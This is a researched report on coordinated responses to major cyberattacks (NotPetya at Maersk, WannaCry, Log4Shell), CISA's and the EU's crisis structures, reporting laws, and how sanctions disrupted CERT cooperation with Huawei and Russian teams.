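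Maersk carried about one in seven of the world's shipping containers. The day before the NotPetya attack, an administrator with control over its whole network had logged in to the server that ran M.E.Doc. Adam Banks, then a senior technology executive at Maersk, told Computer Weekly that NotPetya stole the administrator's credentials and infected 55,000 client computers and 7,000 servers within seven minutes. Shutting down the network took six to eight hours, too long to save it. Only eight of the 3,492 computers in the Copenhagen office still worked.

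Banks described what he did next in a talk covered by Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025* (2025). He sent a few analysts to a café to find out whether Maersk was the target, then phoned the chief executives of Microsoft and IBM. Microsoft's chief executive told him it wasn't the first such call that day. Microsoft broke the encryption, but each machine had to be treated separately, so Banks decided to rebuild the Windows systems from scratch.

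Banks says Deloitte and IBM supplied 10,000 extra people. Deloitte counts about 130 in its own team, so either most of the others came from IBM or Banks counted people much more broadly. Unaffected companies lent him cloud engineers. Maersk couldn't buy enough USB sticks to send its offices clean software, so Microsoft, IBM and Deloitte sent the software over their networks to their own local offices, which copied it onto sticks.

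To rebuild, Maersk also needed a copy of Active Directory, the Windows service that stores accounts and permissions. NotPetya had ruined every copy except one in Lagos, Nigeria, where a power cut had taken the server offline. A local administrator removed the hard drive, and Maersk's corporate jet collected him and the drive. Banks thinks this saved up to four weeks. Another Maersk executive, Andy Powell, also placed the server in Lagos, according to Riviera's *Maersk’s chief information security officer shares how the company changed*. However, BTW Media's *The day global shipping lost its digital memory* cites a journalist's reconstruction that places it in Ghana.

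*World's Biggest Shipper Back Online After Massive Cyberattack* (Smith, 2017) reports that Maersk reopened its key applications on 3 July. Full recovery took three months. The company reported a financial impact of $250 million to $300 million. Banks later put the cost at $700 million, excluding lost revenue.

Banks believes so many companies helped because Maersk was open about the attack. Maersk's size must have mattered too. A small Ukrainian firm couldn't have phoned the head of Microsoft or sent a jet to fetch a hard drive, and would have depended much more on its national CERT.

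### The two attacks compared

| | WannaCry | NotPetya |
|---|---|---|
| Warning time | 59 days from the patch to the attack | 105 days, but the patch didn't block stolen credentials |
| Chokepoint | One domain name that every copy checked | M.E.Doc's update system before the attack, and none afterwards |
| Who acted first | Victims who reported it, then a researcher at a private company | Victims, who disconnected their own networks |
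| What crossed borders | Samples of the worm, indicators and the addresses of infected machines | Indicators, details of the entry route, technicians and clean software |
| What stopped it | The registration of the domain name | Disconnection, or a lack of further machines to infect |

### How much was luck

Security companies routinely look for unregistered domain names, and Virus Bulletin's *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero* (2017) argues that someone was bound to register this one. The registration therefore owed little to luck, though it was lucky that the name turned out to be a kill switch.

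The timing still mattered. WannaCry infected 7,000 computers in its first hour, according to JD Supra's *U.S. House Holds Hearing on WannaCry*. If it reached 200,000 in the six hours before the registration, it averaged nearly 39,000 new infections an hour over the last five. Another hour's delay could have added tens of thousands more. The registration came at 10 am on the US East Coast, when many American offices had only just opened. Thompson said that luck had played a significant role in limiting the damage, particularly in the United States. The attack also came on a Friday, when most doctors' practices in England were about to close for the weekend.

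Several parts of the response succeeded because of coordination, not chance. Hutchins learned from the sharing platform that the failures were connected. Huss's post corrected a dangerous misunderstanding within minutes. Police and response teams used a private company's data to warn victims in many countries. Without the kill switch, though, these efforts would have done little to slow the worm on the first day, because warnings take hours to reach people and patches take longer to install.

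NotPetya had no kill switch like WannaCry's. Countries shared information about the worm, but it had already done most of its damage inside companies like Maersk. In an attack this fast, response teams can do more to help victims recover and warn those not yet infected than to save networks already under attack.

### Naming the attackers

Symantec told Congress on 15 June 2017 that shared code and reused network addresses linked WannaCry to Lazarus, a group the FBI had connected to North Korea. Neino declined to name a culprit at the same hearing, because attackers can plant misleading clues. The US government formally blamed North Korea in December, seven months after the attack. Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan and New Zealand supported the accusation.

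Britain and the United States blamed Russia for NotPetya in February 2018, nearly eight months after the attack. *Russia Blamed for ‘Costliest Cyberattack in History’* (Meyer, 2018) describes this step as unusual. Australia, Canada, Denmark and several other countries also blamed Russia.

These announcements came far too late to help with the response. The NHS had ended its emergency after a week, and Maersk had finished rebuilding months earlier. Victims needed to know how the programs spread, and Neino complained that the media's interest in who was responsible had distracted from defense. Maersk did urgently need to know whether it was the intended target, because an attacker who had singled it out might try again during the recovery. But it could find that out by learning who else had been hit, without identifying the attacker.

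### The dispute over the NSA's secret

The *Washington Post* reported in May 2017 that the NSA had used EternalBlue for more than five years, then told Microsoft about the flaw after learning that someone had obtained the tool. Two days after WannaCry struck, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the leak to the theft of missiles from the US military. He wanted governments to report flaws to software makers instead of stockpiling them. In his view, an agency that keeps a flaw secret leaves everyone exposed, including its own country's citizens, and can't guarantee it will stay secret.

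US officials replied that criminals, not the NSA, had built the ransomware. Defenders of stockpiling software flaws add that the flaws let agencies spy on terrorists and hostile states, and that rivals would keep theirs even if the United States gave up its own. They also note that Microsoft had released a patch before the tool leaked. In November 2017 the White House published its rules for deciding which flaws to disclose. The rules require agencies to weigh a flaw's intelligence value against the danger to the public, but still allow them to keep it secret.

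Earlier disclosure by the NSA might not have helped most of the NHS, because many trusts ignored the available patch for two months and might have ignored an earlier one too. Windows XP users, however, would probably have received a patch years before the attack if the NSA had reported the flaw in 2012, when Microsoft still supported XP. Earlier disclosure would have helped less against NotPetya, which could still have spread with stolen credentials.

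## Standing public-private defense groups and the Log4Shell response

The Conficker coalition had to recruit members, agree on rules and find the right officials while the worm was spreading. WannaCry and NotPetya spread too fast for anyone to do that. A standing group does this work in advance by enrolling companies and agencies, keeping communication channels open between emergencies, and writing joint plans for likely attacks. The US group was four months old when it had to respond to Log4Shell, a flaw in the Log4j logging software, in December 2021.

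### Two kinds of standing group

CISA founded the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative on 5 August 2021, under a new law that let it draw up cyber defense plans with companies. By May 2024 the collaborative had 321 partners from 12 critical infrastructure sectors, according to *Optimizing CISA’s Cyber Operational Collaboration Platform* (2024), a review by the outside advisers on CISA's Cybersecurity Advisory Committee. Members include Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Verizon. They share threat information with the government, practice responding to attacks and help write public guidance, which later included a playbook for AI security incidents.

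Jen Easterly, who then ran CISA, said companies were used to dealing with the government through lawyers and government affairs staff. She wanted them to send technical people and plan for the most serious threats before a crisis.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) brings individual specialists into its own teams part-time through its Industry 100 program. They work from one day a week to one day a month, and their employers keep paying their salaries. Each needs a security clearance. According to the NCSC, the program had 160 participants in October 2025, 43 of whom had joined that year. Host teams rated more than 80% of them "valuable" or better, though the ratings may be generous because the teams don't pay for the help.

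A specialist who knows the NCSC's staff can explain to an employer what the government needs and tell the government what the employer is seeing. But someone who comes in one day a month will probably be elsewhere when an emergency starts. For security companies that can't spare staff even that often, the NCSC runs a looser group called Cyber League. The American model is better for reaching hundreds of companies at once, but it needs permanent staff to keep them in touch.

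### How coordinated disclosure is supposed to work

In coordinated disclosure, a researcher who finds a flaw reports it privately to the software's maker. The maker confirms the flaw, then writes and tests a fix, while both sides keep the details secret under what is called an embargo. The maker then publishes the fix and a warning together, so users can install the fix before most attackers understand the flaw. Researchers often set a deadline, commonly 90 days, after which they publish even if the maker has done nothing.

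This works well when one company makes the product, knows its customers and can send them an update. Log4j met none of these conditions. Volunteers maintain it under the Apache Software Foundation, a nonprofit, and programmers have built it into thousands of software packages. Apache has no list of those packages, because anyone can download Log4j for free without registering.

The flaw dated from 2013, when the volunteers accepted a feature that a member of the public had written. The feature let Log4j look up data on other computers while writing a record, without checking whether those computers could be trusted. For example, an attacker could type a specially written line into a login box. When the program recorded the failed login, Log4j would follow the instruction in that line, fetch code from the attacker's server and run it.

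### From a private report to a public scramble

The dates below come from the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022). The board was a US panel that studied major cyber incidents.

| Date in 2021 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 November | An engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba e-mails Apache a description of the flaw and a demonstration of an attack |
| 29 November | Apache's volunteers start reviewing a fix on a public website |
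| 6 December | They post a test version that contains the fix, without a security warning |
| 9 December | BoundaryX, a Chinese security company, posts a partly redacted picture of a working attack on WeChat |
| 10 December | Apache releases the fix earlier than planned, and CISA tells users to install it |
| 13 December | CISA opens a website of guidance and a shared list of affected products |
| 17 December | CISA orders civilian federal agencies to deal with the flaw within two weeks |

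The Alibaba engineer followed the accepted procedure and Apache did roughly what its policy required, but the vulnerability stayed secret for only 15 days. China reportedly penalized Alibaba for telling the Chinese government too late.

One weakness was that Apache's volunteers write their code in public, so anyone watching the project could compare the proposed fix with the old code and work out what was wrong. BoundaryX's post analyzed the test version, so the board suspected that the company, or someone connected to it, had found the flaw that way. The board couldn't confirm this because BoundaryX didn't answer its questions.

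Apache could have warned the makers of affected products privately, but it judged an embargo impractical because so many people used Log4j. Simple arithmetic supports that judgment. Suppose each company that learns of a flaw has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking it. The chance of keeping the secret is then 98% among 20 companies but only about 5% among 3,000. Telling only the largest companies would have been safer, but everyone else would have learned of the danger late, which was van Breda's complaint about Cisco.

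Apache's fix was only the first of many. A hospital that used a scheduling program containing Log4j usually had to wait for the program's maker to release its own update, and that maker might have been waiting for one of its suppliers. In the meantime, many organizations deleted the vulnerable part of Log4j, blocked suspicious traffic or unplugged machines.

Attackers could act as soon as the Log4Shell flaw became public, and one company saw a spike in scanning for vulnerable machines less than two hours later. Five days after disclosure, the Internet company Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempts a second to exploit the flaw. Some of this traffic came from security researchers, and many organizations couldn't tell the research from attacks.

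The attention also led researchers to examine Log4j more closely, and by 28 December they had reported four more flaws. The recommended version changed three times in under three weeks, so teams that had worked through a weekend to update thousands of machines had to start again.

### What the standing group contributed

The collaborative's members gave CISA 17 analyses of the threat that they published days later, and some material they never made public. CISA set up Slack channels where member companies exchanged indicators and described attackers' methods. One member told the board that these channels were especially useful early on.

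The shared list was probably the most useful output, since it partly made up for Apache's lack of a customer list. It listed which products contained Log4j and what to do about each. Security researcher Kevin Beaumont and the Netherlands' national cybersecurity center helped CISA set it up, and many other researchers then sent in entries. Anyone could read the list or contribute to it without belonging to the collaborative.

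CISA could give orders only to civilian federal agencies. In January 2022, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, threatened legal action against companies that failed to protect consumers' data from the flaw. The board heard anecdotal reports that the threat prompted many companies to act. It saw a useful division of labor in which CISA provides expertise and regulators impose penalties.

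Many responders got their first warning from Twitter. The collaborative sped up analysis in the following days, when responders had too much information. Apache, software makers, journalists and several governments were all issuing advice, and defenders wanted one source they could trust. CISA largely became that source, though unverified posts on social media sometimes appeared before its guidance.

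The board's praise for CISA deserves some caution, because CISA's director commissioned the review and lent the board staff and resources. A CISA official also supplied the figure of 17 analyses. Still, the analyses are a specific benefit that the Conficker group lacked, since its members struggled to find anyone in government to warn.

### What the Cyber Safety Review Board found

The board consulted nearly 80 organizations and individuals. It found no significant attacks on critical infrastructure through Log4Shell, and less exploitation overall than many experts had predicted. It was cautious about this result because many organizations didn't record attacks that used the flaw, victims rarely had to report them, and nobody kept a central count. The board therefore couldn't say how much of the relatively good outcome was due to the response.

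The burden on defenders was clearer. One federal department spent 33,000 hours protecting its own networks, or about 16 years of work for one full-time employee. Such efforts delayed other work, including fixes for other flaws, and contributed to burnout.

The board called Log4Shell an "endemic vulnerability" and expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for "perhaps a decade or longer", which would mean until 2032 or beyond. Owners often don't know that a product contains Log4j, because it may be buried several components deep. A software bill of materials is meant to solve this by listing a product's components. But none of the groups the board asked had used one to find Log4j, partly because the lists weren't standardized and often left out version numbers.

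The organizations that responded best already knew what software they had, and had people ready to act. Few managed both.

Apache's developers said automated testing would have missed the flaw. The board concluded that an experienced security reviewer could have spotted the danger in 2013, but the volunteers had no money for one. It recommended more investment in open source security and a trial of paid maintenance for software that critical services depend on.

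In January 2025 the incoming Trump administration dismissed the members of all the Department of Homeland Security's advisory committees, including the board, which was then investigating Salt Typhoon. The board could not compel testimony and relied on voluntary answers even for Log4j. But it had assembled a detailed public account that no single company or response team could have written.

### Members' complaints

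In February 2024, several members of the collaborative complained anonymously to Politico that mismanagement was hampering it, according to The Record's *CISA advisors urge changes to JCDC's goals, operations, membership criteria*. They said it was slow to act on their tips and had too few technical experts. Companies have less reason to keep sending tips if they see little happen. Sharing centers face the same problem.

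CISA's advisers reviewed the collaborative that spring and made three recommendations. First, it should concentrate on live and potential incidents and spend less time on policy. Second, it should explain who could join and what members had to do to stay. Third, it should keep a directory of members' skills so staff would know whom to call, and test its arrangements in an exercise at least twice a year. CISA (2024) agreed to clarify the membership criteria within 60 days of accepting the recommendation. The collaborative still needed such criteria almost three years after its founding, which supports the complaint that its purpose was unclear.

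The same advisers heard praise for the rapid two-way exchange of intelligence after Russia invaded Ukraine. The collaborative apparently worked best in a crisis, when members shared an urgent problem, and less well between crises, when they had to decide what to do. The review doesn't measure how often CISA acted on a tip or how long it took, so it is hard to tell how common the bad experiences were. Easterly acknowledged that the government had not always been responsive or added value.

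### Losing the people who make the calls

The collaborative had few federal employees and relied on contractors to write memos, arrange meetings and keep in touch with more than 100 federal agencies. Its main support contract expired on 25 July 2025, and the number of contractors fell from over 100 to 10, according to people who spoke anonymously to Cybersecurity Dive. Kristi Noem, then secretary of homeland security, had insisted that her office approve almost every contract in the department, and the renewal was waiting in a queue of more than a thousand. CISA said it was taking steps to avoid any effect on its operations but didn't say what they were.

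This is a risk of having a central hub. The companies still had their own experts and could call one another, but a lapse in paperwork removed most of the people who connected them with the government.

CISA has lost about a third of its staff since early 2025. In August 2026 House Democrats asked GAO to find out which capabilities it had lost with them (DiMolfetta, 2026, *House Democrats want answers on what CISA lost in workforce cuts*). By September the agency had about 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance and was giving priority to operational teams and regional staff (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). New employees can't immediately replace relationships that took years to build. In October Lindsey Cerkovnik, who helped oversee CISA's work on software flaws, announced that she was leaving after nearly six years.

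The agency promised deeper partnerships in a four-year strategy published the same month. Some companies have started to organize without it. In May, Geller (2026) reported in *New cybersecurity industry coalition aims to lead US critical infrastructure protection* that a new Alliance for Critical Infrastructure wanted to change how the country plans for a major cyber crisis. An industry group is less exposed to federal budget cuts than the agency, but it can't issue emergency directives.

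### More attacks, and more flaws than volunteers can fix

These losses came before a surge in attacks by people using AI agents. Britain's NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September 2026, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. The NCSC said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind. It also said good security practice would stop nearly all of those it had seen.

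Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, about eight times the daily rate in the spring, when it received fewer than 200 a month, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). Many are thought to involve AI, but the regulator's count doesn't show how many. According to Newsweek, the FBI warned on 5 December that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October.

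AI also finds flaws for defenders, faster than maintainers can fix them. The AI company Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws its models have discovered. A critical review by VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Only about 4% of the total were marked as fixed. The true share may be higher, since some reports were probably recent and maintainers may have fixed flaws still not marked as fixed in the ledger.

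Log4Shell was a single flaw, and Apache's volunteers had a fix ready for testing within two weeks. They would struggle with dozens of reports at once, because they have to check each one, write a fix and make sure it doesn't break anything. If they miss disclosure deadlines, whoever found the flaws must either publish details that attackers can use or keep a growing number of flaws secret. Secrecy also gives less protection than it used to, since an attacker with a similar AI model may find the same flaws independently.

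Companies that search for flaws with AI could ease the burden on maintainers by sending a tested fix with each report and paying them to review it. The board's proposed trial of paid maintenance would help too. More money for CISA would get warnings to users faster, but users would still have to wait for a volunteer to write the fix.

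## How the European Union escalates a large cyber crisis

Each of the 27 governments in the European Union (EU) is responsible for responding to cyberattacks on its own territory. To coordinate them, the EU has a written plan for how information about a large attack should pass from technicians to ministers. National response teams establish what is happening, crisis managers judge how serious it is, and ministers decide what the EU should do together. The EU bodies involved support the national teams but don't command them.

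### Technicians, crisis managers and ministers

The NIS2 Directive of 2022 is the legal basis for the first two levels. It requires member states to maintain response teams and organizations in important sectors to report serious incidents. Article 15 governs the CSIRTs Network, which consists of the national teams and CERT-EU, the team that serves the EU's own institutions. If a team asks for help with an incident in its country, the others discuss it and, where possible, respond together. An earlier directive created the network in 2016, and WannaCry was the first real incident in which national teams used it.

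Article 16 of NIS2 formally establishes EU-CyCLONe, a network of the officials who manage cyber crises in each EU country. They assess the consequences of an attack, propose ways to limit the damage and help ministers decide what to do. *A Blueprint for Collaborative Cybersecurity Operations Centres* (Fysarakis, Mavroeidis and colleagues), which predates NIS2, explains that the network began as a way to put the EU's 2017 crisis plan into practice.

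Ministers work through the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments. The Council's procedure for major emergencies of any kind is called Integrated Political Crisis Response (IPCR). It is based on a 2018 Council decision, not on NIS2. The Council has used it in several emergencies, including the COVID-19 pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

| Level | Body | What it passes on |
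|---|---|---|
| Technical | CSIRTs Network | Combined national reports, likely causes, and advice on whether the incident is large-scale |
| Operational | EU-CyCLONe | An assessment of the impact, and options for limiting it |
| Political | Council, through IPCR | Decisions on the joint response, and requests to EU bodies to fill gaps |

An attack on an EU institution follows a separate path at first. CERT-EU coordinates the technical response, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, passes relevant information to EU-CyCLONe. A large-scale attack hit the Commission itself in November 2026, and it was unclear whether data had leaked, according to Euronews' *EU Commission hit by large-scale cyberattack with data leakage unknown* (2026).

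### Who can raise the level

The current plan is the Council of the European Union's *EU blueprint for cyber crisis management* (2025), adopted on 6 June 2025. It is a recommendation, so governments have no legal duty to follow it. It defines four degrees of trouble:

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Incident | An event that compromises data or digital services |
| Significant incident | One that causes, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss for the organization, or considerable damage to others |
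| Large-scale incident | One that exceeds a member state's capacity to respond, or significantly affects at least two member states |
| Cyber crisis | A large-scale incident that stops the EU's internal market from working properly, or seriously threatens public safety in several states or the whole EU |

An attack can count as large-scale even if it hits only one country. A small state would run out of specialists sooner than Germany, so the same attack could be large-scale there but not in Germany. This approach is sensible for deciding who needs help, but it makes incidents hard to compare. Under the blueprint, EU-CyCLONe has until June 2027 to agree on a common severity scale.

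EU-CyCLONe and the CSIRTs Network each decide whether to activate, so either can start work without the other. The government that holds the Council's rotating presidency decides whether to activate IPCR, after consulting the Commission, the EU's foreign policy chief and, where appropriate, the affected states. This doesn't apply when a state invokes the solidarity clause, a treaty provision on mutual help.

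The EU's Integrated Political Crisis Response (IPCR) has three levels. At the lowest, the presidency opens a web page where governments and EU bodies share information about a developing crisis. In information-sharing mode, the Commission and the EU's diplomatic service also write joint situation reports. In full mode, the presidency convenes roundtables to coordinate the response.

In September 2026, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen proposed letting any member government call a meeting of all 27 after an attack (Martin, 2026, *EU chief wants joint response to cyberattacks, sabotage*). This would reduce the Council presidency's power to decide whether an attack deserves political attention, but it would not help governments agree on a response once they had met.

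### ENISA, the Commission and NATO

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, provides the secretariat for both networks. It helps combine national reports, organizes exercises and can help a country handle an incident if asked. It also prepares reviews after major incidents, but only if the state concerned approves, so a government can block a review of its own failures.

The Commission is normally an observer in EU-CyCLONe. It becomes a member when a large-scale incident has or is likely to have a significant impact on services covered by NIS2. Its main job is to connect the cyber response with other emergency systems. For instance, if an attack stopped trains carrying medical supplies, the Commission would pass information between EU-CyCLONe and transport and civil protection officials.

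It also has overall responsibility for the EU Cybersecurity Reserve, a pool of outside incident response services that states can request. Help should arrive within 24 hours of a request.

The link to NATO is looser. The blueprint recommends that the Commission and the foreign policy chief name contact points for a cyber crisis and look for better ways to share information securely. CERT-EU and NATO's cyber specialists have had a technical agreement since 2016. Austria, Cyprus, Ireland and Malta belong to the EU but not NATO, which helps explain why the blueprint says cooperation must include all member states and respect the EU's right to make its own decisions.

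### What changed from the 2017 plan

The Commission issued the first blueprint in September 2017, a few months after WannaCry and NotPetya. That blueprint identified the bodies involved and sorted them into the same three levels. The 2025 version keeps those levels, along with the principles that states have primary responsibility and that everyone should protect confidential information.

The earlier plan had no standing network of crisis managers to connect technicians with ministers. In a briefing paper from that period, the European Court of Auditors, which audits EU spending, warned that the EU had not yet fully integrated cybersecurity into its crisis coordination. The 2025 version gives the connecting role to EU-CyCLONe and takes account of newer tools such as the reserve.

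The crisis plan also gave EU-CyCLONe a year to draw diagrams of who sends what to whom. The Commission has until the end of 2026 to propose a compatible set of secure communication tools, which the Council, the networks and others are supposed to agree on by the end of 2027. The plan therefore still lacks an agreed set of communication channels, more than nine years after NHS staff had to fall back on WhatsApp during WannaCry.

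### The reporting clocks

Escalation depends on someone reporting the attack. NIS2 requires the affected organization to report it. Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, has put a similar duty on manufacturers. The table gives the deadlines, including those from the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page.

| | NIS2 | Cyber Resilience Act |
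|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Organizations in covered sectors | Manufacturers of digital products |
| What they report | Significant incidents | Flaws that attackers are using, and severe incidents affecting product security |
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 24 hours of becoming aware |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Final report | Within a month of the notification | Within 14 days of a fix for an exploited flaw, or a month for a severe incident |
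| Recipient | The national response team or authority | A national response team and ENISA, through one platform |

Suppose a manufacturer learns at 9 am on 1 October that attackers are using a flaw in its remote-access software. It must send an early warning by 9 am on 2 October and a fuller notification by 9 am on 4 October. If it releases a fix on 20 October, its final report is due by 3 November. If the attackers used the same flaw to break into a hospital, the hospital has its own NIS2 deadlines, which start when it discovers the incident.

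ENISA receives both product reports and information about significant cross-border incidents, so it can connect them. It must tell EU-CyCLONe if a product report matters for managing a large-scale incident. During Log4Shell, nobody in Europe had a comparable legal right to hear from manufacturers that attackers were exploiting their products.

Companies that fall under several laws have overlapping reporting duties. A software company that serves banks may also have to report under the EU's financial rules and, if personal data leaked, under its privacy law. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* notes that the thresholds and recipients differ and that the deadlines are only superficially similar. The EU AI Act separately requires its own incident reports.

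The Commission's proposed Digital Omnibus of 19 November 2025 would amend NIS2 and let companies meet several reporting duties through a single entry point. This would save victims time during an emergency, but it would not by itself align the thresholds. A second package, proposed in January 2026, would strengthen ENISA's operational role, according to *Cyber Activity Balance 2025* (2026) by EuRepoC, a research project that tracks cyberattacks.

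The platform for product reports opened on schedule, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *Eighteen Days to CRA Reporting* (2026). Preparations ran late, though, and on 19 August, about three weeks before the reporting duty began, ENISA had still not published the final web address, according to *Reminder* (2026) by SIQ, a Slovenian testing and certification company. The platform has operated for less than three months, which is too short to show whether the reports lead to faster warnings or fixes. It also creates a new risk, because a collection of reports on flaws that have no fix yet would be very useful to an attacker.

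### A rehearsal and a real attack

ENISA has run Cyber Europe, a large crisis exercise, every two years since 2010. The eighth edition, on 10 and 11 June 2026, simulated attacks on railways and shipping. Digital Watch's *Cyber Europe 2026 tests EU response to large-scale cyber crises* describes a scenario in which attackers compromised port logistics and ship navigation, which halted cargo and endangered safety. Cross-border trains stopped, ransomware hit transport authorities and ticket services, and sensitive passenger information leaked.

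At the technical level, teams had to analyze the attacks and exchange findings. GOVCERT did this for Luxembourg, according to the government's *Luxembourg participates in the pan-European cybersecurity exercise Cyber Europe 2026* (2026). The country's High Commission for National Protection coordinated the national response, alongside the transport ministry and the railway authority. The scenario also called for coordination at the political level, because stopped trains and closed ports in several countries would meet the definition of a large-scale incident and could become a crisis.

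The exercise tested the 2025 blueprint and, for the first time in the series, the reserve. Participants had to follow ENISA's procedure for requesting outside help. The European Commission said the lessons would help consolidate the blueprint, but it did not say how well participants did. Exercises also make the system look better than it is, because everyone knows the date and has staff ready. They are more useful for exposing unclear procedures and introducing people who may need to work together later.

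A similar but real attack in September 2025 disabled an IT supplier and disrupted airports in Berlin, Dublin and Brussels, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Rechnungshof* (2026). The attack came within four months of the blueprint's adoption and probably met its definition of a large-scale incident, since it affected three member states. Under the blueprint, the three national teams would share what they knew about the supplier's systems, and the CSIRTs Network would advise EU-CyCLONe on whether the incident was large-scale. EU-CyCLONe would assess the effect on air travel and brief the Council.

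There was little reason for full political activation, because airports needed working check-in systems more than they needed ministers to meet. Outsiders can't easily judge how well the lower levels worked, because the blueprint doesn't require either network to announce its activation or publish what it did.

### What the auditors found

The best outside assessment is an audit that the European Court of Auditors published in September 2026. The auditors judged the EU's measures for detecting and responding to significant incidents only partially effective, according to a Portuguese news report, RTP's *Falhas na partilha de informação dificultam resposta da UE a ciberataques* (2026). *EU Auditors Warn Information-Sharing Gaps Are Hindering Cyber Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that they thought the EU's €1.4 billion cybersecurity budget was doing some good but that insufficient information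 sharing was limiting its benefits.

One cause was that roles were not formally defined, which hampered cooperation between national response teams and EU-CyCLONe. This is serious because the 2025 blueprint was supposed to clarify how a crisis passes from technicians to crisis managers.

The auditors also criticized the European Cybersecurity Alert System, a set of cross-border hubs meant to spot attacks early. Two hubs, ATHENA and ENSOC, had not started work because of procurement delays, and the system lacked cooperation agreements, technical standards and a common way to classify incidents. The system was not fully running after roughly 20 months, according to Euronews' *The EU spent billions on a cyberattack shield* (2026). At the time of the inspection, nobody was vetting the organizations that received EU cybersecurity money, so sensitive information might have reached foreign governments.

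Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Muncaster that Europe should learn from CISA's Automated Indicator Sharing and its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative. Their record in the United States is weak support for his advice, since Automated Indicator Sharing has lost most of its participants and the Collaborative has lost most of its contractors.

### Too many bodies, too little information

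Critics can point to the number of bodies and systems involved. Besides the two networks, the blueprint lists CERT-EU, ENISA, Europol, the cross-border hubs, a board for the EU's institutions, a military response network and several general crisis systems. A victim's report could pass through many of them before anyone acts on it.

A good argument for having two networks is that the levels need different people. An analyst who can take malicious software apart may not know how to advise a minister on closing a port. The blueprint also discourages new sector bodies that would duplicate EU-CyCLONe. These points do not justify the Commission's cyber situation center, founded in 2022 with support from outside contractors. The auditors found that it duplicated ENISA's work on monitoring threats.

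National security is a harder obstacle to sharing information. NIS2 doesn't require states to supply information if disclosing it would harm their essential security interests, and it excludes public bodies that work in defense or law enforcement. The blueprint only encourages states to share news of significant incidents. If foreign spies hacked a defense ministry, its government could lawfully hide the attack from the other 26 member states, even if the same spies had hacked their ministries too.

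Governments may withhold information because revealing how they detected a spy could expose an intelligence source, and because a secret shared with 26 other governments is more likely to leak. They would probably not have accepted NIS2 without the exemption. A state can share indicators without saying where it found them, and the blueprint includes plans for secure channels for material at the EU's lowest level of classification. These options reduce the loss of information, but only if the state is willing to use them. The EU is therefore likely to have the least complete information about state-sponsored attacks, which are among those that most need a joint response.

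National teams also differ in skill, and the networks can only combine what those teams detect and report. NIS2 provides for peer reviews of a state's capabilities by experts from at least two other countries, but participation is voluntary. The CSIRTs Network discusses a team's readiness only if that team asks.

Some evidence suggests that common rules help weaker teams. Fysarakis and colleagues cite an ENISA survey of 444 response teams, which found that the 2016 directive had improved incident response and brought national capabilities closer together. The reserve can now lend specialists to an overwhelmed team. But a team has to notice an attack before it can ask for help, so the reserve is least useful to countries with the weakest detection. Compulsory peer reviews would identify those countries sooner, though governments that guard information about their networks may be reluctant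 to agree to them.

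## How sanctions, secrecy and rivalry break cooperation

Even allied EU governments sometimes withhold information from one another, and cooperation between rival states can fail in more ways. Sanctions can make it risky for response teams to talk to each other, and governments can demand early access to reports of unfixed flaws. Some national CERTs belong to intelligence agencies, which makes foreign teams wary of them. Even a service that everyone uses can come close to collapse if it relies on a single government for funding.

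### Huawei and the export rules

In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications equipment maker, on its Entity List, which restricts exports of goods and technical information to the companies it names. FIRST is a nonprofit registered in North Carolina, so it has to follow US export law, and it suspended Huawei that September.

The suspension shut Huawei out of the special interest groups where members discuss threats and FIRST's automated platform for sharing information on malware, according to FierceTelecom's *Cybersecurity global forum FIRST suspends Huawei*. FIRST said it regretted the decision and would work with both Huawei and the Commerce Department. It wrote in its *Annual Report 2019-2020* (2020) that sanctions and export restrictions had forced it to suspend "teams in good standing". According to the Council on Foreign Relations (2019), the legal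 difficulty was that it was unclear whether the information members exchange counted as a restricted export.

US export rules largely exempt published information. The Linux Foundation (2019), which supports open source projects, therefore told its communities that working on open code, attending meetings and paying membership fees fell outside the rules. It dealt separately with the private lists a few projects use to warn companies about a flaw before announcing it. Much of what FIRST's members exchange is also private. Huawei could presumably still read a public (TLP:CLEAR) advisory, but sending it a restricted (TLP:AMBER) warning, which is more useful during an attack, was legally doubtful.

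The engineering association IEEE also restricted Huawei employees in 2019, to protect its volunteers from legal risk. It lifted the restriction after receiving clarification, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *IEEE Lifts Restriction on Huawei Employees*. In June 2020 the Commerce Department changed its rules so that American companies could share certain technology with Huawei when developing technical standards together. A similar exemption for incident response would spare FIRST from guessing what the law allows. The argument against such an exemption is that detailed warnings can help attackers as well as defenders, and US officials accuse Huawei of helping China spy, which the company denies.

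### Russian and Belarusian teams

On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia invaded Ukraine, Europe's TF-CSIRT suspended the accreditation of RU-CERT, a Russian team accredited since 2005. The public record gives no reason for the suspension. In late March, FIRST suspended its Russian and Belarusian members.

The fullest available list of the Russian teams comes from CovertAction Magazine, a partisan outlet hostile to US policy, which credits the Russian news organization RBC. The list includes RU-CERT, the Russian central bank's team, Kaspersky's teams and those of five other companies. According to the magazine, FIRST presented the measure as sanctions but spared Russian companies that had moved and opened offices in the United States or Europe. If so, FIRST based its decisions partly on where a company operated, not only on whether it was on a sanctions list.

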